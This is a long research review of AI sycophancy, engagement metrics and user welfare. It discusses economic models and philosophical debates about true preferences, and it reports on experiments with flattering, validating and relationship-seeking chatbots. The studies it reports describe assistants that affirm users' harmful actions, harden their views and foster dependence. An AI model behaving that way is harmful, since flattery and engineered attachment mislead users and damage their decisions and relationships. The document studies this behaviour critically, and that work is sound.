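Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of a company that infers what people want from what they do. They compare the company to a party host who kindly refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. They assume the company wants to maximise its users' welfare, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users and not from pursuing advertising revenue.

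The user has two sides, which they call system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive and only reacts to the item in front of it, such as a post or a video. System 2 looks ahead. It decides whether to open the app at all, and it can end the session, but only when system 1 isn't already reaching for the next item. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is interested.
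- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the chance, after each item, that system 1 carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Then it has had enough, but system 1 may keep the user there for a further *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses *W* each time, because she could have been doing something else. Adding the phases together gives:

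expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness adds to the session length and subtracts from welfare. System 2 can foresee this, and if expected welfare falls below zero, it doesn't open the app. Suppose that *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, and that the company gradually makes its content more moreish:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected session length | Expected welfare |
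|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0, as she stays away | 0 |

The company can see session lengths but not welfare, so every change that lengthens sessions looks like an improvement until the user suddenly deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce that they are quitting a platform are often among its heaviest users. They also prove that if the company can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

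Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If the company had left moreishness at 0 and raised *q* to 0.8, by making content that stayed interesting for longer, the average session would also have been 5 items, but welfare would have been 10 instead of 1. The company can't tell from session lengths alone which of these changes it has made.

In practice, a change will often make content both more moreish and more enjoyable. Suppose each item's value in the example rises with moreishness, so that *v* is 3 + 2*p*. Welfare then rises from 4 to a peak of 5 when *p* is 0.5, and falls to zero when *p* is about 0.88. The average session is 3 items long at the peak and more than 9 when welfare reaches zero, so a company that aims for the longest sessions will go well past the setting that maximizes welfare.

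Engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare even when users have no trouble with self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Suppose the short video has the original numbers but no moreishness, which gives a session length of 2 and welfare of 4. A padded series with a *v* of 1.5 and a *q* of 0.8 gives a longer session, 5, but lower welfare, 2.5. An assistant that takes six exchanges to settle what it could have settled in one would also score well on engagement. But if none of the options is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, aiming for engagement gives users nearly the best possible result.

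This work is theoretical and doesn't measure how moreish any real product is. It also describes a feed better than a conversation, because a chatbot user usually has to type something before the next reply arrives, which gives her a moment to stop. An assistant that ends every reply by offering to do more may shorten that moment. Training on ratings instead of session length wouldn't remove the problem, because people rate an answer just after reading it, when, in the job application example, flattery is worth 2 to them and candour 1.

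### Why reflection may not have the last word

Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model, without trying to prove it, that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. Infante and colleagues think economists make this kind of assumption too easily. They criticize "preference purification", which means treating someone's inconsistent choices as mistakes, working out what she would have chosen without the mistakes, and counting the result as what she wants. They argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychologists have no evidence of any such agent.

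An experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) illustrates the difficulty of telling what people would choose on reflection. Some students received a coffee mug and said what price they would sell it for, while others chose between receiving a mug and receiving various sums of money. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, yet the median valuation was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. It's hard to think of a good reason for the gap, but the gap doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

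Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If nothing determines how to weigh health against enjoyment, he may conclude that neither option is better overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is nearer the front, and acting on that feeling breaks no rule of good reasoning. His choices can therefore depend on the display, as Joe's do, so asking what Joe would choose if he reasoned perfectly doesn't reveal a hidden preference.

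Infante and colleagues make a similar point about a real case of reflection. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. That pair of preferences is inconsistent with Savage's own theory of rational choice. After redescribing the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets, he reversed the second preference, feeling that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues accept that he reached a view he could live with. But they see no reason to think it would have been wrong if different reflections had led him to change the first preference instead.

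*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purified preferences against part of this criticism. It argues that the idea doesn't need an inner rational agent because it can rest on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. On this view, a woman who wants an honest opinion but also wants to hear only praise has clashing attitudes, and we can say so without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her. This seems right, but noticing the clash doesn't tell us which attitude she should give up, and the mug experiment raises the same difficulty. Infante and colleagues also narrowed their charge slightly in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), where they acknowledged that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of those they had criticised, did not fully endorse the approach.

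Philosophers have also questioned whether anyone could compare all the lives open to her, as the most ambitious version of the idea requires. On Peter Railton's account, what is good for a person is what she would want for her actual self if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could have such knowledge of every life open to her. To judge the life of an Amish woman who has never known any alternative, a fully informed adviser would have to know how that life feels to someone who has known no other, which she can't do while remembering the alternatives. She might live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that we have a clear idea how someone would react to that, or why her reaction would show what is good for her. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what a person notices about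 a life, and how it strikes her, depend on traits that living differently would change. There may therefore be no single point of view from which she could compare all her possible lives, and an adviser who managed to do so might be too unlike her for the adviser's preferences to show what is good for her.

Most decisions about an AI assistant require much less than this. A user doesn't have to imagine living every possible life to judge whether she would still choose the flattering setting after a night's sleep and a fair account of how it works. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments are therefore strong objections to defining someone's good by what an all-knowing version of her would want, but they give little reason not to let her think again. They matter more when a choice could change the person making it. Someone deciding whether to spend years with an AI companion may not be able to tell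 beforehand what she would care about afterwards.

Even modest reflection starts with a question, and how the question is asked can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form their preferences on the spot. More people favour a medical treatment when doctors give its survival rate than when they give the equivalent death rate. People also express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. A provider that asked "Do you want honest feedback?" would probably hear yes more often than one that asked "Do you want criticism even when you're upset?", and neither wording is obviously the neutral one.

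Reflective judgements can also change over time. Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, considers a seventy-year-old who comes to regret a choice he once endorsed after careful thought. Nagaraj asks whether the earlier endorsement or the later regret should count, and doubts that reflection alone can decide. He also warns that an AI that helps people reflect may steer them towards whatever it treats as important, which would make their considered preferences partly the AI's work.

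These objections are stronger in some cases than in others. The household on the expensive tariff would change its mind once it saw the prices, so its choice is a mistake whether or not people have an inner rational agent. In the mug and cafeteria cases, people may have no considered preference to discover. The job applicant falls in between. Her two choices conflict, but unlike the mug prices, they have consequences she can learn about. If she found out that she had lost three jobs because of flattery, she would have a reason to prefer one choice over the other. Some users' ratings may hide a considered preference for candour, but a provider can't assume that all do.

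### Relying only on choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel offer a way to judge people's welfare without deciding which of their conflicting choices is the real one. They say that someone *unambiguously* chooses A over B if she never picks B when A is available, whatever the circumstances. Circumstances here are features of the decision that may affect what she picks but that an outside evaluator treats as irrelevant, such as when she chooses, how the options are presented or which is the default. By their criterion, moving her from B to A then makes her better off. If she sometimes picks A and sometimes B, the criterion doesn't rank them.

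In the job application example, she picks flattery in the moment and candour in advance, so the criterion doesn't rank flattery against candour. It can still rank other pairs. Suppose a rude answer is just as informative as the candid one but hurts, so it is worth −3 now and +2 later. It scores −3 + 1 = −2 in the moment and −0.5 in advance, while candour scores 1 both times. She would pick the candid answer over the rude one at either time, so the criterion counts a switch from rude to candid as an improvement, and nobody has to claim to know her true self.

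Under this criterion, unambiguous choices can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so every finite set of options has at least one that nothing else beats. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. When someone's choices are fully consistent, the criterion gives the same results as ordinary revealed preference.

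It can also justify an option that a person never picks from a particular menu. Suppose a shopper picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. One could say that taking nothing was best for her, because she chose it, or that the jam was best, because she picks it over everything else when the choice isn't overwhelming. Bernheim and Rangel think her choices alone don't show which view is right. Similarly, when a user abandons a long settings menu, that doesn't show she was happy with the defaults.

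Because the criterion is so cautious, it often gives no answer in the cases people argue about, such as the choice between flattery and candour. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to leave out some choices, such as those made when somebody had confused or manipulated the chooser, provided that the analyst states the reason openly and, where possible, justifies it by objective standards. Infante and colleagues reply that deleting suspect choices purifies the data much as other economists purify preferences.

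They have a point, although the two procedures aren't equally risky. If we ignore an instruction that someone wrote at midnight after a screaming match, we still have other instructions that she actually gave, whereas working out what she would have wanted with perfect self-control means inventing one. But choosing which instruction to ignore can be just as contentious. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the choice made in advance, because temptation hasn't yet set in. Others would trust the choice made in the moment, because they think people who decide from a distance think too much and forget how good the reward feels. Bernheim and Rangel think a person's choices can't settle this disagreement, so whoever settles it has to use their own judgement.

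### Whether preferences are the right thing to aim at

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI researchers rely too heavily on preferences in their work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values. They dispute four claims, and they say most researchers accept some combination of them: that people behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences; that being rational means maximising expected utility; that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying her preferences; and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences added together.

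They argue in part that a ranking of two answers leaves out the reasons for it. A ranking would show that the nurse rejected an answer, but not that she did so because the dosage was hard to find. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty and kindness, then weighs those standards against one another if she can, and then decides. An AI that learned only the final ranking could easily misjudge what she would want when she faced new options.

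Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people can't always weigh their values on one scale. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small bribe to choose one would make her prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this kind of gap in her preferences, because it assigns every option a number, so any two options must be either ranked or equal. SuperReasoner could have such a gap between cake and fruit. They also cite experiments in which real people have such gaps.

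Their alternative is to align an AI system with standards that suit its role. A general-purpose assistant should aim for the ideal of a good assistant, and a system with a narrower job should meet the standards of that job. They would still let AI systems learn from preferences within narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Under their approach, a provider could ask what a good adviser owes someone about to send off a job application, without having to discover whether the applicant truly prefers flattery. Most people would expect the adviser to give an honest opinion.

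This avoids the search for a true self, but a good assistant still does more or less what its user asks, so somebody has to decide which of the user's wishes to follow when they conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also keep some trust in reflection. When they discuss how an AI might infer what people want, they favour models that give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. They describe their arguments as brief and don't claim that any is decisive.

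A liberal would worry more about who writes the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on its standards. Strangers could then have a say in whether the woman who told her assistant always to take her side may have a partisan assistant at all. Her sister could also have a say, which the sister doesn't have when an assistant follows only its user's preferences, however carefully considered.

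## Do people prefer AI that agrees with them, and does it harm them?

The job applicant chose flattery because invented numbers made it more attractive in the moment. Since 2025, researchers have studied several thousand real people in similar situations. Many liked an AI that took their side, and in some experiments it made them surer of themselves and less willing to make peace with others. In another large experiment, an ordinary, mildly flattering chatbot seems to have helped people make decisions. The results depend heavily on what people were discussing and what the researchers compared the AI with.

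### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, all from writers whom the forum's readers had voted to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

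This seems to mean 49 percentage points. People endorsed 39 per cent of the actions in the advice requests, and the models' rate was apparently 48 points higher. The models endorsed 51 per cent of the actions in the forum posts, where the human rate was zero because of how the researchers had picked the posts. They endorsed 47 per cent of the actions in the harmful statements. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

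For the advice requests and the harmful statements, the rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For the median model, only 885 replies to the 3,027 advice requests counted. An assistant that usually gave no verdict could therefore score as very sycophantic if most of the verdicts it did give were favourable.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, counted the arguments a chatbot gave for each side, rather than its verdicts. They set up the chatbot to resemble ChatGPT and found that 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported whatever the user was already leaning towards. They then sent standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them also favoured the user's side, and the bias showed no significant upward trend since 2024. On this measure, assistants are biased towards the user's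 view but far from one-sided, because more than a third of the considerations still point the other way.

### Quarrels, politics and money

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four forum posts. The forum's readers had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were after endorsement than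 after disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, but one point out of seven is still a lot for a single conversation. A warmer tone did not detectably change these judgements. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent in the endorsing condition.

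These experiments compare agreement with disapproval, so they don't show how agreement compares with getting no advice. The gap of 1.03 points could have arisen because agreement made people surer of themselves, because criticism made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, and they report that people often took neutral replies as approval. The effect is also harder to call harmful in the real conflicts than in the imagined ones, where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be at fault. A woman whose brother has been stealing from their mother may be right not to apologise to him, and the ratings don't show whether a person in a real conflict is in her position or owes an apology.

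Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, used a comparison closer to no advice at all. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first of three experiments, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some with one instructed to question them, and some with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The later experiments covered abortion, immigration and healthcare and used newer models. The three experiments had 3,285 participants in total.

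The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones made them less so. But the standard chatbot had no effect on attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. This difference matters for what users should be able to choose, because the woman who tells her assistant always to take her side is asking for something like the validating chatbot, whereas leaving her settings alone would give her something like the standard one.

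Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. The facts changed people's attitudes, while the validation was what people enjoyed. A provider might therefore be able to keep much of the friendliness people like without hardening their opinions, provided the assistant didn't select its facts to suit them.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the usual worries about sycophancy. About 1,500 people each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger, dividing money between savings and a share fund, or estimating a tax bill. In most tasks, their choices could affect their pay. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either talked for about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot or with a version given an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning,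 or went straight to the decision.

For each task, Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation as:

average choice of people leaning towards a higher answer − average choice of people leaning towards a lower one

Without a chatbot, this gap was 1.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices are spread). The ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.11 and raised the second group's by 0.10, which narrowed the gap by about a fifth, to 0.81 (figures are rounded). Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3 per cent had expected the gap to widen. With the more sycophantic version, 77 per cent of the considerations supported the user, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot, so the extra sycophancy only cancelled out the moderating effect of the advice.

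Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who lean toward one view have often overlooked the arguments against it, so the few opposing arguments they hear carry more weight. Users may also discount praise, as an employer discounts good grades from a school that gives everyone an A. This account fits the finding that, in tasks with a correct answer, people made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot.

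The result needs some qualification. Three tasks offered only two options, which can make random noise look like moderation. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' certainty about those choices instead, the overall effect fell to 0.13. They also treat increased certainty as a sign that the chatbot had given people useful information. But the more sycophantic version raised certainty more than the ordinary one and seems to have reduced errors less, so people can evidently become more certain just because somebody tells them they are right.

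### Three weeks of agreement

Those conversations were all brief. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot for the experiment. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreeing with the user could do harm.

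People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Users of the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with other people, but they became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

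Ibrahim and colleagues think people were comparing their friends and relatives with the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. For users of the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. The researchers link 41 per cent of the fall in satisfaction to this narrower gap. That is plausible, but they randomly assigned the chatbots, not the feeling of being understood, so something else could explain the link.

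In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect to need slightly more effort to get a friend, relative or partner to understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked the problem through enough. If the woman in the quarrel felt this way, she might not ring the friend who would have asked how her sister was coping.

The three-week experiment found no detectable effect on people's intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them. Emotional well-being was no worse with the sycophantic chatbot than with the others. The difference in social satisfaction is between two kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't show that sycophantic AI left people less satisfied than they would have been without AI. The neutral chatbot was also unlike most products, because the researchers added a second step to strip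 validating language from its replies.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Subject | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving AI | Conflicts with other people | Judgements of oneself and intentions |
| Rathje and colleagues | Conversation about pets, and other chatbots | Politics | Attitudes and certainty |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | 30 decision tasks | Choices, mostly with money at stake |
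| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral AI | Personal problems | Satisfaction with social life and where people seek advice |

The choice of comparison probably explains a good deal. Ibrahim and colleagues ran another experiment in which 1,099 people considered conflicts after talking to either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. One conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that part of the gap Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* came from their disapproving chatbot changing people's minds. It doesn't refute their result, because blaming someone isn't the same as being unwilling to apologise.

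The two groups also disagree about what ordinary sycophancy looks like. Cheng and colleagues report that the agreeing chatbot in their live conversations endorsed users about as often as leading products do. Conlon and Schwardmann consider their ordinary chatbot typical too. Both could be right, because the first group measured verdicts and the second measured arguments. An assistant can tell the woman that she handled the quarrel well and still mention that her sister may be exhausted. In the experiments on conflict, though, sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, and that omission may have caused much of the harm.

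An assistant can also check a tax calculation against the rules even if the user has made a mistake, but when a user complains about her sister, all its information about the sister comes from the user. It therefore has less basis for correcting her, and the user's self-image is more at stake in a quarrel than in a tax calculation. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but sharing $3 with a stranger is very different from a family quarrel. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm when identity or ego is involved.

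Incentives could matter as well. People who say in a survey that they are unwilling to apologise lose nothing by saying so, and they may still apologise later. People who could lose money by ignoring a good counterargument have a reason to listen to it. However, AI that agrees with people can still harm them when the task is impersonal. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a well-known puzzle in which they have to discover a hidden rule. People tend to test examples that fit their first guess, even though they would learn more from an example that breaks it. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this work as evidence that AI may strengthen that tendency.

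Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, nobody can yet say how much each difference contributes. One useful test would have some people discuss real conflicts with an ordinary assistant and others just think for a few minutes, then compare the two groups.

### How much agreement people want

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than the disapproving ones. They also trusted the agreeing AI more, and in the live chats they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested demand more directly by letting 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say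 it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

These results show that people prefer agreement to neutrality or criticism, but not that they want more agreement than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although the evidence for that difference is weak. Switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 raised the usefulness rating by 0.18 points, so the choice of model mattered more to participants than the extra flattery did.

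Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern when they made a model more or less sycophantic than usual. They told GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or very sycophantic, or gave it no special instructions. In one experiment, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of these versions. In another, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was told to remain respectful. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the version with no special instructions.

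With only about 50 people per version, each of these experiments could easily have missed a small preference. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.56 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting the 0.2 that Ibrahim and colleagues found for social satisfaction, an experiment would need nearly 400 people per group. But the much larger experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann also found no preference for extra sycophancy, so it's reasonable to think that approval stops rising near the level of sycophancy ordinary assistants already show. Users may even find obvious flattery off-putting. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) cites experiments in which agreement reduced trust when the assistant was also very friendly,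 because people found it inauthentic.

That would give providers little reason to make their assistants more sycophantic, but it would also discourage them from making the assistants less so. Even the ordinary level of sycophancy can reduce accuracy. In Naveed and Fain's tests, when simulated users pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 per cent and the very sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. Yet the quality of people's finished emails didn't differ significantly, so a more accurate assistant doesn't produce better results in every task. None of these experiments tested GPT-6, which OpenAI has since made less flattering for people on its cheaper plans.

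### What people would want if they knew

People's choices in these experiments don't match what others say they want from AI. Truthfulness was the most common request in the survey by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, yet Naveed and Fain found that people were least satisfied with the most accurate assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how important various kinds of support would be from a person or from an AI. Those asked about a person placed much more weight on emotional support and validation than those asked about an AI. But in the later experiment, most people chose the chatbot that was best at making them feel understood. Different people answered different questions, so these results don't show any individual choosing against their own stated wishes.

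There is better evidence that some people misunderstand what they are choosing. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that people often described a sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed their views. A person who picks an assistant because she wrongly thinks it is impartial might choose differently if she knew it was sycophantic.

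None of these researchers tested that by explaining the effects to people and asking them to choose again. Telling participants that an AI had written the advice didn't reduce its influence, but they weren't told that the AI would agree with almost anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles is enough, since most people chose the sycophantic chatbot even after trying the alternatives. But their participants chose between unlabelled chatbots after three exchanges with each, and didn't know what three weeks of use might do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether warnings or prompts to reflect would change people's preferences.

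Some users have noticed AI sycophancy on their own. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 Reddit posts about ChatGPT, and more than 140,000 comments on them, from the second half of 2025. Some people caught the assistant praising ideas they knew were bad, and wrote instructions to make it more critical. Others, often dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought its affirmation. The researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, so these users aren't representative. But their posts are a reason not to assume that everyone who understood sycophancy would reject it.

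An informed user's choice might also depend on the size of the effects. If she learned that using a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks might lower her satisfaction with her social life by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, she could reasonably decide that feeling understood was worth it. She might decide differently about a setting that made her a full point more certain that she was right in a quarrel with her sister, especially if she wanted the quarrel to end.

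## Do people still endorse the AI they chose after weeks of use?

A user who picks a friendly assistant over a colder one after a ten-minute trial shows which one she preferred at the time. A month later she may have tired of the friendliness, or followed advice that turned out badly. She may also have grown so used to the assistant that she protests when the company takes it away. Researchers have looked for all of these outcomes, but they have rarely asked users directly whether they would choose the same assistant again.

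### A month with a warmer or colder AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults, run between April and June 2025. In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions about a month later. Everyone talked to the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied how much it behaved like a friend. The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences, and confided in the user. The relationship-avoiding versions were cold and formal.

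The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer before it produces the next word. Kirk and colleagues assembled nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They then searched for another list of numbers, *v*, that made the first kind of reply more likely when they added it at a particular layer, and less likely when they subtracted it. If *h* stands for the model's own numbers at that layer, steering replaces them with:

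*h* + λ*v*

Here λ is the dose. If one of the model's numbers is 2 and the matching number in *v* is 0.4, a dose of 0.5 raises the 2 to 2.2, and a dose of −1 lowers it to 1.6. The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model as it was.

A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler than steering, but participants could have overridden it. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25, at doses stronger than any in the trials. Participants therefore got their randomly assigned dose, whatever they asked for. This makes the dose's effect much easier to measure, but because nobody chose their AI, the trials can't show whether people go back on such a choice.

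Raising the dose made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5. The warmer versions in the trials were probably more agreeable too, and the results don't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreeableness.

After each conversation, people rated the AI on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging than they had at first. At that rate, the remaining difference would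 disappear after about twelve more sessions, but the trial ended too early to test this.

A company that tests a new personality for only a day or two could therefore badly overestimate how much people will like it later. People still preferred the warm versions after four weeks, but by a smaller margin than at first. They never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful.

A warmth dose of 0.5 was the most engaging and produced the strongest attachment and the most interest in having AI companions in future. At a dose of 1, people liked the AI less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel around robots that look almost human. They also had an AI grader score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the median model from 2025 behaved like Llama at a dose of about 0.28. If that estimate is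 roughly right, the typical 2025 model was already more than halfway from the unsteered Llama to the dose that produced the strongest attachment.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out or continue it). The two usually go together, but a man may check his phone more often than he did a year ago and enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the AI. Their main measure of wanting was "separation distress", which they assessed by asking people each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over.

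Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, plus 0.61 points a week for each unit of dose. The warm and cold versions were 1.5 units apart on average, so the difference in distress between them grew by about 0.61 × 1.5 × 3 = 2.7 points out of 100 over the three weeks between the first and last measurements. This effect is small and was barely statistically significant. Most of the overall rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Some of them may have been sorry that a paid study was ending, though this wouldn't explain why distress rose faster with the warmer versions.

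The researchers also tested whether people would give up time for the AI. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye or finish at once for the same pay. In the four-week trial, 44 per cent said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as in the single-session trial, but the researchers had not assigned people to the two trials at random.

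Four weeks with a relationship-seeking version also raised people's interest in seeking AI companionship by about 6 points. A single session had no such effect a month later. This makes it harder to use people's later wishes to check their earlier ones, because someone who says after a month that they want more of the same may have acquired that taste during the month.

Averages can hide people who react in opposite ways, so the researchers estimated a trend for each participant:

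| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Over half of the participants came to like their AI more. Another 23 per cent liked it less but felt sadder at parting, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would add one person to this group. The number needed falls to 11 if those with the warm version also discuss emotional topics and those with the cold one discuss politics. The table doesn't show the size of each change, so someone whose liking fell by a point counts the same as someone whose liking fell sharply.

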